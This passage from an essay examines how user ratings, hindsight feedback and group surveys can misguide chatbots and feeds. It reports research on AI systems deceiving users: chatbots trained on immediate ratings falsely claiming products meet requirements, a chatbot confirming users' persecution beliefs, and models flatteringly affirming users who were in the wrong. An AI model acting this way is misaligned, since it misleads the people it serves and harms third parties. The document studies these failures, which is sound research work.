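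The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading content beforehand posted 10.2% more after a correction. There is weaker evidence that they also posted 8.3% more misleading content. These users had just received a public explanation of what was wrong with their post, with links to evidence, so a lack of prompts to think about accuracy does not fully explain why they keep posting.

So notes work mainly by informing readers, and for that purpose they count as repair by measurement. X asks real people about a real note and publishes what they agree on, rather than ruling on the claim itself. But X chose to require agreement across viewpoints, so a correct note that one side refuses to accept stays hidden. Chuai and colleagues point out that only a small proportion of proposed notes ever appear. The teacher is also unlikely to benefit, because an invented story about one person at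 one school may ruin her year without ever attracting enough raters for a note to appear.

Meta has introduced a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and YouTube and TikTok are testing their own.

### Rating the advice after seeing the outcome

The shopper will find out about the television at home, without strangers having to correct him, but by then he will have already given the chatbot a thumbs-up.

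Lang and colleagues had studied a related problem in *When Your AI Deceives You* (2024), which showed in theory that RLHF can teach a system to deceive evaluators who see only part of what it does. For example, an evaluator may rate an assistant that hides an error message above one that reports it. The shopper's problem is different. He could read every word the chatbot wrote and still misjudge the advice, because its value depends on something that hasn't happened yet.

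Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing the advice. The foresight value is what the user expects to get out of it at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value is what the advice is worth in light of its consequences:

foresight value = Σ (probability the user gives an outcome × worth of the outcome)

hindsight value = Σ (probability of the outcome given the facts × worth of the outcome)

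The chatbot can raise the foresight value without improving anything, because what it says influences how likely the user thinks each outcome is. Suppose the shopper insists on 8K and none of the televisions has it. In Liang and colleagues' scoring, buying nothing is worth 0 and buying a product that fails the requirement is worth −1. A suitable product is worth up to 1, depending on whether he could have paid less. Assume the lie would leave him 90% sure of getting a television worth 1.

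| Chatbot's answer | What the shopper does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of these has 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "This one has 8K" | Buys it | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |

The lie is rated 0.8 higher than the honest answer if the user rates the conversation immediately, but 1 lower if he rates it after unpacking the television. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards false optimism, even when users are sincere and only want a good television.

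Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it means letting people make bad purchases to collect data. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead. After the user makes a choice, a language model acting as a "world model" predicts what would happen next, such as whether the product meets the user's requirement. The evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating.

The method depends on a world model that predicts the outcome from the facts and the user's choice, without using the conversation as input. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution therefore doesn't improve the picture in the simulated outcome. The chatbot can still influence the outcome by changing what the user buys, as good advice should.

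Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be very accurate, since the chatbot gains nothing by exploiting the user's hopes if they don't affect the simulated outcome. This is true of false optimism, but other errors could still do damage. For example, if the world model wrongly gave every television 8K, the chatbot would earn reward for selling any of them. The evaluator also remembers the conversation, so charm may still raise the chatbot's rating slightly.

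They also prove that seeing further ahead brings the comparison between two systems closer to the truth. Let γ be the weight a user gives to each step compared with the one before. After the evaluator has seen N steps, the steps still unseen can change the difference in value by at most

γ^(N+1) × (best reward per step − worst reward per step) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0 (an immediate rating), about 3.1 when N is 10 and less than 0.05 when N is 50. The result assumes that the evaluator actually observes those steps, which is reasonable for televisions.

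To test the method, Liang and colleagues built an online marketplace with ten types of product. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three products, and the user had to ask about them. Some features were unspecified, so the chatbot could make up favorable answers. A larger language model played the users and supplied the ratings.

With immediate ratings, one of the two small models reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true value to users fell to −0.71. It had learned to say that products met requirements they did not meet. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true value was 0.18. Even when the small model served as its own world model, true value was positive, at 0.12. The pattern was the same for advice on restaurants and online courses.

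They then recruited 200 people to talk to two versions of a chatbot in the marketplace. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
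| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart when most companies would ask for a thumbs-up, even though one chatbot left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. That chatbot's immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so even careful analysis of them would not have revealed which conversations had gone badly.

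This is the best evidence that hindsight feedback can repair a false belief, but it has limits. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the chatbots companies now deploy. Simulated people provided the ratings used in training, though a study with real people confirmed the benefit. In that study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have been rated lower in hindsight. The high average utility suggests that the chatbot hadn't mainly learned to do this, but a company would need to watch for it.

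A more basic limit is that questions in the marketplace have clear answers. Someone who buys a television soon finds out whether it has 8K. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that many real decisions unfold in stages, with causes that are hard to identify. In hindsight, the user with the cold would still credit the antibiotics for her recovery. A simulator could tell her that she would have recovered anyway, but she would then be relying on its medical knowledge rather than her own experience.

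When outcomes are clear, a company may not need a simulator. A shop already knows which products customers return, and it could ask about the chatbot's advice when they return them. Simulated hindsight is best understood as a forecast of the ratings these customers would give. The company can check that forecast by asking real customers, which it couldn't do with a guess about what a perfectly rational shopper would want.

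### When nothing reveals the mistake

The man who suspects his colleagues will probably never have a moment that shows him the truth, as unpacking the television did for its buyer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025 to see how often chatbots contribute to beliefs like his.

They looked for what they call disempowerment potential. This is the risk that a conversation leads a user to believe something false, make value judgements that are not authentically their own or act against their values. One language model first filtered out conversations where this was plainly not an issue, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales:

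| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates questionable beliefs or fails to challenge them | Claude confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life |

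More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, so this standard is easy to meet, and Sharma and colleagues don't present their results as precise estimates.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development. Claude mostly endorsed what users already suspected, as the flattering version of GPT-4o had done, and seldom invented the false belief itself. In some of the worst conversations, users described being watched or persecuted, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built a more elaborate theory on each reply.

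Sharma and colleagues applied the same scales to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

That alone doesn't mean the users were harmed, since a person can ask for a moral opinion, enjoy the answer and think no more about it. So the researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. They told Claude things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others had adopted a false belief and acted on it, such as by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users still expressed the belief and didn't express regret.

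Users gave far fewer thumbs-up than average to conversations with signs of regretted or inauthentic actions, but more than average to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief.

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the two groups. They detected unwanted actions largely through expressions of regret, and people who express regret to a chatbot are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. They detected false beliefs through remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. Other users may have come to doubt Claude's claims and never gone back to say so. The data also can't show how the same people would have rated a more sceptical answer. The contrast still matters for anyone who trains on approval. Users who regret sending a message can at least report the problem, but those who still believe a falsehood report a success, and training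 on their reports makes further falsehoods more likely.

Companies don't usually train directly on thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate prompts and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. They then generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to pick the best from batches of increasing size. If the model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common as the batches grew.

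These replies stayed about as common as before. A model that always avoided them would have chosen differently, so better options were often available. The preference model didn't show the bias in the raw thumbs-up data, but it did little to correct it either. The prompts were artificial and the software that classified the replies was noisy, so a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

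### Why asking later doesn't help him

A delayed survey works when time or events change a person's mind. Time doesn't help the man who suspects his colleagues, because he reads each new event as further proof. He takes silence when he enters the room as a sign that they were talking about him, and normal conversation as an attempt to cover it up. After a month he may be more grateful to the chatbot than he was on the first day. A company that trusted his rating more because it came later would make its mistake worse.

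An accuracy prompt won't help either, since he is already thinking about accuracy and would say that the claim is true. It is also hard to have other people judge the conversation, because it is private and they may not know enough. Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. A crowd can't check whether a stranger's boyfriend loves her the way it can check whether a politician said something.

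The company also can't just find people who changed their minds and learn from them. People who realize that a chatbot misled them may stop using it, so that only those who still believe it answer the survey. Even if the survey reached everyone, the company would have to decide whether the former believers or the current ones were mistaken before it knew whose ratings to train on. This approach therefore fails the harder half of the test for repair.

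### Who decides what is true

Giving someone information and asking again can still measure their preferences. If the platform shows the parent a statement from the school and the parent withdraws the story, the withdrawal reflects a preference the parent actually holds at that time. The party guest likewise had an actual preference once the host had told him about dinner.

But the choice of facts can decide the answer. The chatbot that convinced the man about his colleagues also gave him information and then received his approval. The school's statement differs from the chatbot's "CONFIRMED" in being true, but neither person's rating can establish that, so somebody has to judge whether it is true on other grounds.

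This takes much more judgement in some cases than in others. The television comes with a specification that the buyer can check. For the antibiotics, the developer has to rely on medical research, which is better evidence than one patient's recovery. Nobody at the company knows what the man's colleagues are doing, but the developer can still see that the chatbot had no grounds for confirming his suspicion. It can penalize such unfounded confidence without ruling on every claim, though the developer has chosen this standard of evidence, and the man's ratings would count against it.

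People's actual preferences do partly support such a standard. Pennycook and Rand note that an overwhelming majority of participants say it is important to share only accurate news. The man would probably also say he wants the truth, and he would mean it. Measurement can show that people want accurate answers, but not which answers are accurate.

If good evidence changes a misinformed user's mind, a survey can record his new view of the chatbot, but if he rejects the evidence, there is no revised rating to collect. One can still argue, in the manner of full-information theories, that he would prefer an honest chatbot if he knew the facts, but he doesn't have that preference.

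## Harms to other people that a satisfied user does not report

The chatbot used by the man who suspects his colleagues also affects those colleagues, who have to work beside someone who thinks they are spying on him. His ratings of the chatbot don't cover what that is like for them. Even if he learned the truth and rated the advice again, he would still be reporting on his own life rather than theirs.

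Harms to people other than the user are externalities. So are benefits to them, as when good advice makes the user easier to live with, and the user's ratings miss both.

### How perfect ratings can pick the worse outcome

Ana and Ben share a flat and have quarrelled about money. Each privately asks a chatbot who is right. If both get candid answers, they make up and have 5 points each. A flattering answer gives whoever gets it 2 more points, but that person then refuses to apologise, and the other loses 5 points.

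| | Ben gets candour | Ben gets flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gets candour | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 0, Ben 7 |
| Ana gets flattery | Ana 7, Ben 0 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

Suppose the company can measure satisfaction perfectly, by asking Ana and Ben a year later when both are calm and know all the facts. Whatever Ben's chatbot tells him, Ana is 2 points better off with flattery, and the same holds for Ben. If the company gives each user the answer that makes that user happiest, it will flatter them both, and each will end up with 2 points instead of the 5 they would get if neither were flattered.

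An A/B test would lead to the same mistake. If the company tosses a coin to decide whether to flatter each user across many such pairs, the flattered users average 4.5 points (half have 7 and half have 2) and the others average 2.5. The test correctly shows that flattery is worth 2 points to the person who receives it. But the people who lose 5 points are equally likely to be in either group, so their loss cancels out of the comparison.

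More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help. The company would have to ask Ana about the effects of the advice Ben received, or ask them whether they would rather both get candour or both get flattery.

### Advice about someone who is not in the conversation

Real chatbots often take the user's side against somebody else. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 11,587 prompts and counted how often each affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position. A language model sorted the replies, and the researchers checked its sorting against human judgements.

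On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often on average. Cheng and colleagues also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature, the models affirmed the action 47% of the time.

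Stanford University (2026) describes a prompt in which a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship, and the girlfriend had no say in whether that was a good answer.

The Reddit comparison is a little unfair to the models. The researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the poster, so the human rate is zero by construction and a model could differ from it only by being too lenient. The general advice questions don't have this problem, and their results are in the same direction. The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, so current chatbots may well do better.

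### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where online voters had found the person in their position at fault. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The researchers varied whether the reply was warm or neutral, and whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the last experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

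The table gives the difference the flattering version made, in points on a 1-to-7 scale and as a percentage of the other group's average.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (−28%) | −1.03 (−21%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

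Neither a neutral tone nor the knowledge that an AI had written the reply significantly reduced these effects. In an exploratory analysis of what participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to their source. They often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". A company choosing between the versions by approval or expected return visits would have picked the one that made people less likely to apologise.

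The user may lose a friend and later wish the chatbot had been blunter, and a rating collected a month afterwards could record that regret. But the user may also be content without the friend, who is still waiting for an apology. The user's later ratings will not reflect the friend's loss, so that harm needs a different remedy.

Cheng and colleagues collected data only from users, not from the other people in the 800 real conflicts, so the harm to those people is inferred from the missing apologies. The inference is strong for the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had judged the user to be at fault. It is weaker for the live chats, because some participants may have been in the right, and a disapproving chatbot could have persuaded them to make apologies they didn't owe. The experiments also compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, because people tended to read neutral replies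 as approval. They therefore can't show how either compares with getting no advice.

### Whose judgement should the chatbot match?

The main published criticism concerns the human comparison. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but questions their method. According to Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng doubts that highly rated online comments reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

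In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared the models with outsiders with no stake in the conflict, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. It is still unknown whether close friends would flatter more or less than strangers.

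For harm to other people, an outsider's judgment is a better comparison than a friend's. If the user's friends would also have defended the two-year lie, the chatbot's answer is more normal but no less harmful to the girlfriend. Meng's point about empathy matters more for designing a remedy, because a user who feels attacked may close the chat, and candid advice can't help the girlfriend if the user doesn't read it.

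A developer usually can't ask the person a user talks about whether the chatbot's advice served her interests. The conversation is private, she may not know it took place, and asking her would reveal it. The developer could instead recruit couples or flatmates who agree in advance that each may rate the advice the other receives. Users would need to rate their own advice too, because a chatbot trained only on ratings from the user's partner or flatmate could score well by telling every user to apologize and give in.

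Strangers are easier to find, and a developer could pay a panel of them to judge conversations that users have agreed to share, as the Reddit voters judged posts. The panel would hear only the user's side, which should bias it towards the user. The Reddit voters also heard only one side, yet they found against all 2,000 posters. No company has published a test of a chatbot trained on such verdicts, so nobody knows how well they would work as training data.

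### The price of leaving alone and the price of leaving together

On social media, the people harmed are often users themselves. A student may stay on Instagram mainly because everyone else at her college is on it, and her presence makes it harder for the others to leave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* by changing the question they asked.

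The researchers first asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much the students would need if the other participating students at their university were also being paid to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants deactivate, including themselves.

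Real money depended on the answers. For the individual offer, a student named the lowest payment she would accept, and the researchers later drew an amount at random. If the draw was at least as high as her figure, she could get the drawn amount for leaving. Her figure affected whether she got the offer but not its amount, so she had no reason to exaggerate. The group deactivation was less certain. According to the 2023 working paper of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the researchers truthfully told students that it would go ahead if two thirds of the students at their university signed up. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance at about 45%.

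The average answers, from the later brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), changed sign between the individual and the group question:

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, leaving while others stay | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Users, leaving while others are also asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
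| Users, everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users and non-users, everyone leaving together | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

A TikTok user who would need $55 to quit while others stay, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit, considers being the only one off the app $79 worse than nobody using it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. These amounts roughly measure the harm that other users impose on someone who stays off the platform. Viewing records can't show this harm because most people avoid it by joining. Among Instagram users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% said fear of missing out was their main reason for using it.

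This differs from a self-control failure, although in both cases people use something they say they would be better off without. The nurse who stays up watching videos could solve her problem with a time limit that applied only to her, but a student with perfect self-control would still lose out if she were the only one to quit Instagram.

The result doesn't depend on a general dislike of phones or technology companies. Only 5% of participants wanted a world without map apps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. The finding is less clear for TikTok's own users. In the money question, 60% of them put a negative value on the app, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. They may like a month's break on campus more than abolition. College students are also unusually exposed to what their peers are doing. Some members of the research team have founded a company that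 organizes collective breaks from social media.

Bursztyn and colleagues got a different answer when they asked the same students about a change that applied to everyone, and they didn't need to work out what the students would want if they were wiser. A platform could use this method to look for features that people keep only because others have them. For example, it could ask users whether they want public like counts turned off for themselves, and then whether they want them turned off for everyone.

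The group question leaves the problem of how to combine different people's answers into one decision. On average, Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 46% of users put a negative value on the platform. A vote could therefore keep Instagram even though the sum of their valuations favours switching it off. The valuations are also in dollars, which gives more weight to students with more to spend.

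### Re-ranking feeds for their effect on others

Political feeds can also harm people other than the reader. If a feed makes a reader despise the other party, the reader's neighbours and colleagues have to deal with that hostility. Field experiments have begun to test whether ranking posts differently reduces it.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the For You feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains that a language model checked each political post for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The model flagged posts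 with at least four of them, which made up about a tenth of the average feed.

After three days without changes, the extension spent a week pushing flagged posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer flagged posts raised the rating by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while seeing more lowered it by 2.48 (0.17 to 4.79). Each shift is about as large as three years of change in American partisan hostility, but given the width of the intervals, the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. People also reported feeling less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer flagged posts, but not in the survey afterwards.

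Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, praised the design in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025). He also noted that the participants were volunteers who used X in a browser at the height of an election, and that nobody knows how long the effects last.

A much longer experiment found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the same election. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, and others replaced political posts or added news from trustworthy outlets. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards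 their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Support for political violence and empathy for the other side did not change significantly.

Users' ratings of their own experience fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news to the feed reduced hostility by 0.044, one of the two largest reductions, but worsened users' experience by 0.068. A company that asked people only how they liked their feeds would have rejected this change, as one would expect when part of the benefit goes to others. Promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 without a significant loss in user experience, so the trade-off isn't always necessary.

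The commercial cost is less clear. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement in their preprint, but according to The Decoder's report on the published study, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

Feeds can also give people a bad reputation they haven't earned. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a platform similar to X, in which researchers assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks. Northwestern University (2026) reports that ranking by engagement increased outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed.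 Readers of the engagement-ranked feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how much others disapproved of toxic posts. Readers who don't realize they have misjudged other people have no reason to complain about the feed.

These experiments show that a ranking can affect how people feel about others, but they don't test whether better measurement of preferences would reduce the harm. The researchers decided that hostility between parties was bad and chose which posts to demote, without asking the people targeted by that hostility. One of Stray and colleagues' feeds came closer to measuring preferences by showing posts that both Republicans and Democrats were expected to find valuable. But it relied on a language model to guess what each side would think, and on its own this feed had no significant effect on hostility.

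### When people want others to be hurt

Asking everyone affected can still fail to prevent harm when some of them enjoy it. When Twitter readers said which tweets they wanted, they kept the attacks on their political opponents. Suppose a cruel joke about the local teacher gives 1,000 readers 1 point of amusement each and costs her 200 points. If the platform asks everyone, including her, and adds up the answers, the joke comes out 800 points ahead and stays at the top of the feed. With 100 readers, it would have come out 100 points behind, so whether she is protected depends on how many people read the joke.

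The economist John Harsanyi defended adding up people's utilities but refused to accept this result. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* sets out his three arguments for adding them. In one of them, an impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone in the society. In the example, this observer would expect to gain about 0.8 points from the joke, because the chance of being the teacher is only one in 1,001.

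In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), however, Harsanyi excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that our obligations to others rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The readers' other interests still count in full.

The philosopher Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering". In *Laundering preferences* (2010), he observes that a theory based only on amounts of satisfaction can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging that person's sadism. He contrasts filtering the preferences that go into a decision with filtering what comes out, for example through individual rights. A platform can do the first by ignoring readers' amusement at the joke when it calculates the ranking, or the second by counting everything and removing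 the joke under a rule against harassment, regardless of its score.

Idealization can justify only part of laundering. Some readers would stop wanting the joke if they were calm and well informed, especially if they had believed a false story about the teacher. But others would go on enjoying it, and Harsanyi's exclusion applies to them too. He corrected for poor judgement separately. Heath's *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* (1988) describes him setting aside decisions made in rashness or strong excitement. He excluded malice even if it survived that correction and belonged to a person's "true preferences".

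The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered another defence, based on fair aggregation. He argued that counting people's preferences about how others should fare is a form of double counting. A reader who wants the teacher humiliated would have a say over his own life and an extra say over hers. This argument is attractive to a platform that wants to stay neutral because it doesn't require anyone to judge which preferences are wicked.

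A rule against counting preferences about other people's lives would exclude kindness along with malice, because parents who want the teacher left in peace also have such a preference. The rule might also miss some preferences it should exclude, since a reader could say that he doesn't care what happens to the teacher and simply finds the joke funny. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats personal preferences that rest on preferences about others as a separate problem, and much of what people enjoy in a feed involves preferences of this kind.

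Excluding malice while keeping kindness is therefore best understood as a moral constraint. The designer has to judge which satisfactions deserve to count, and a survey can't settle that. The constraint also doesn't give the target a veto. If a newspaper reveals that the mayor took bribes, the mayor suffers and some readers gloat. Even with the gloating excluded, the public has a strong interest in knowing where its money went, so the story stays up. In the teacher's case, once the readers' enjoyment of her humiliation is excluded, almost nothing is left to weigh against her 200 points.

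The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because readers won't admit to spite and some anger at an opponent is deserved. A platform would have to rely on features of the post, such as whether it concerns a private person, whether it accuses them of anything that matters to the public, and whether it is true.

People want attacks on their opponents but not on their own side, much as Ana and Ben each want flattery. A platform could reduce the problem by asking users whether they would give up the first kind of attack to be rid of the second. If most people on both sides said yes, the platform could demote both kinds and still be following its users' actual preferences. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large platform, and it would work only between groups that can hurt each other. The readers laughing at the teacher have nothing to fear from her, so they would gain nothing from such a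 trade.

### Other people's answers and how to weigh them

The missing information about externalities is usually available from real people. The students could put a price on leaving together, the flatmates could rate each other's advice, and the teacher could say how the joke affected her. None of them has to become wiser or better informed first. Measurement is therefore more promising for externalities than for a false belief that nothing will ever correct, although questioning the user, however carefully, will not reveal externalities.

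There is much less evidence that the repair works in practice than that the diagnosis is correct. The experiments on feeds applied the researchers' standards instead of asking other people, and no chatbot developer has reported training on the views of the people its users complain about. Companies also have little to gain from doing so, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise.

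After people answer, someone still has to decide how much each answer counts. The designer can't avoid this decision by leaving other people out, because that gives them a weight of zero. Asking the teacher adds her 200 points to the calculation, but whether they should outweigh the amusement of a thousand strangers is a moral question.

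## Preferences changed by the system that is measured

As far as anyone knows, the readers who laughed at the teacher already had that taste before they used the feed. But a feed or a chatbot can also create the tastes that people later use to judge it.

People use "manipulation" to mean three different things. Nora, for example, used to phone her sister after a bad day and now talks to a chatbot.

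- The chatbot can game the rating. It ends each conversation by asking for a thumbs-up, and Nora obliges, though she would tell a friend that the conversation was nothing special.
- It can change her beliefs. It suggests that her sister is tired of hearing about her problems. Nora still wants a listener who is glad to hear from her, but she no longer thinks her sister is one.
- It can change what she wants. After months of instant agreement, Nora has lost her taste for being questioned, and her sister asks a lot of questions. She isn't mistaken about either of them.

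A confidential survey could reveal the first problem, and a call from her sister could correct the second. In the third case, Nora sincerely says in the survey that she is happy with the chatbot, and she would say so again next month with all the facts in front of her. She might have been horrified last year, but a survey now can't measure the preferences she had then.

The second and third cases are hard to tell apart when a preference depends on a belief. One rough test is to give the person the facts and see whether the old preference comes back.

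### A model in which the person can change

Models of AI training usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the AI does by how much the person likes it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

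- the states the world can be in
- the "cognitive states" the person can be in, which include preferences, beliefs and moods
- the actions open to the AI
- a rule that gives the chance of each next state, both of the world and of the person, after each action
- a reward function for each cognitive state

Each reward function can score any action at any time, even when the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober man can therefore disapprove of what he would enjoy when drunk.

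If one plan is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, the AI should follow it. If no such plan exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

In their main example, a recommender system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he turns back if the system leaves him alone. The original Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100, so no plan is best under both sets of scores.

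If the system exposes him at every one of H steps, and Bob scores each step as the person he is at the time, only the first exposure counts against it:

real-time total = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

The original Bob would score the same sequence at −100 × H, and the final Bob would score it at 100 × H. If the system leaves him alone throughout, he never changes, and all three totals are 10 × H.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Always expose, scored in real time | Always expose, scored by initial Bob | Always expose, scored by final Bob |
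|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, leaving him alone scores higher over one or two steps, and converting him scores higher over three or more. A stronger objection only delays this. If the original Bob scored his first exposure at −1,000, converting him would score higher over thirteen or more steps.

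Bob never favours exposure under his initial preferences, but he favours it under his final ones, even after a single step. Here, asking people later gives the system the most freedom to manipulate them, although it worked well for correcting hasty ratings and finding out about the television. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles standard RLHF, because evaluators compare answers after reading them, when an answer may already have persuaded them. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time are closer to the real-time column.

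### Why the initial self isn't a safe judge

Asking Bob at the start and sticking to his answer, which seems best from the table, can fail because a company may first survey him after he has become a conspiracy theorist. A system that follows that survey will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he returns to his old views, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. New surveys don't necessarily fix it, because Bob will ask to stay as he is.

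Lock-in can also preserve preferences that the person would otherwise have outgrown. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns that Charlie approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought and keeps encouraging them, although he would otherwise have come to question them.

Serving a person's initial preferences can even make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where each step is worth −10 by his new standards.

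The scores alone also can't show which self to trust. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once she is exercising, she is glad it did and wants it to nudge her next time, even if she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone needs a reason other than the scores.

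### Planning further ahead, or less far

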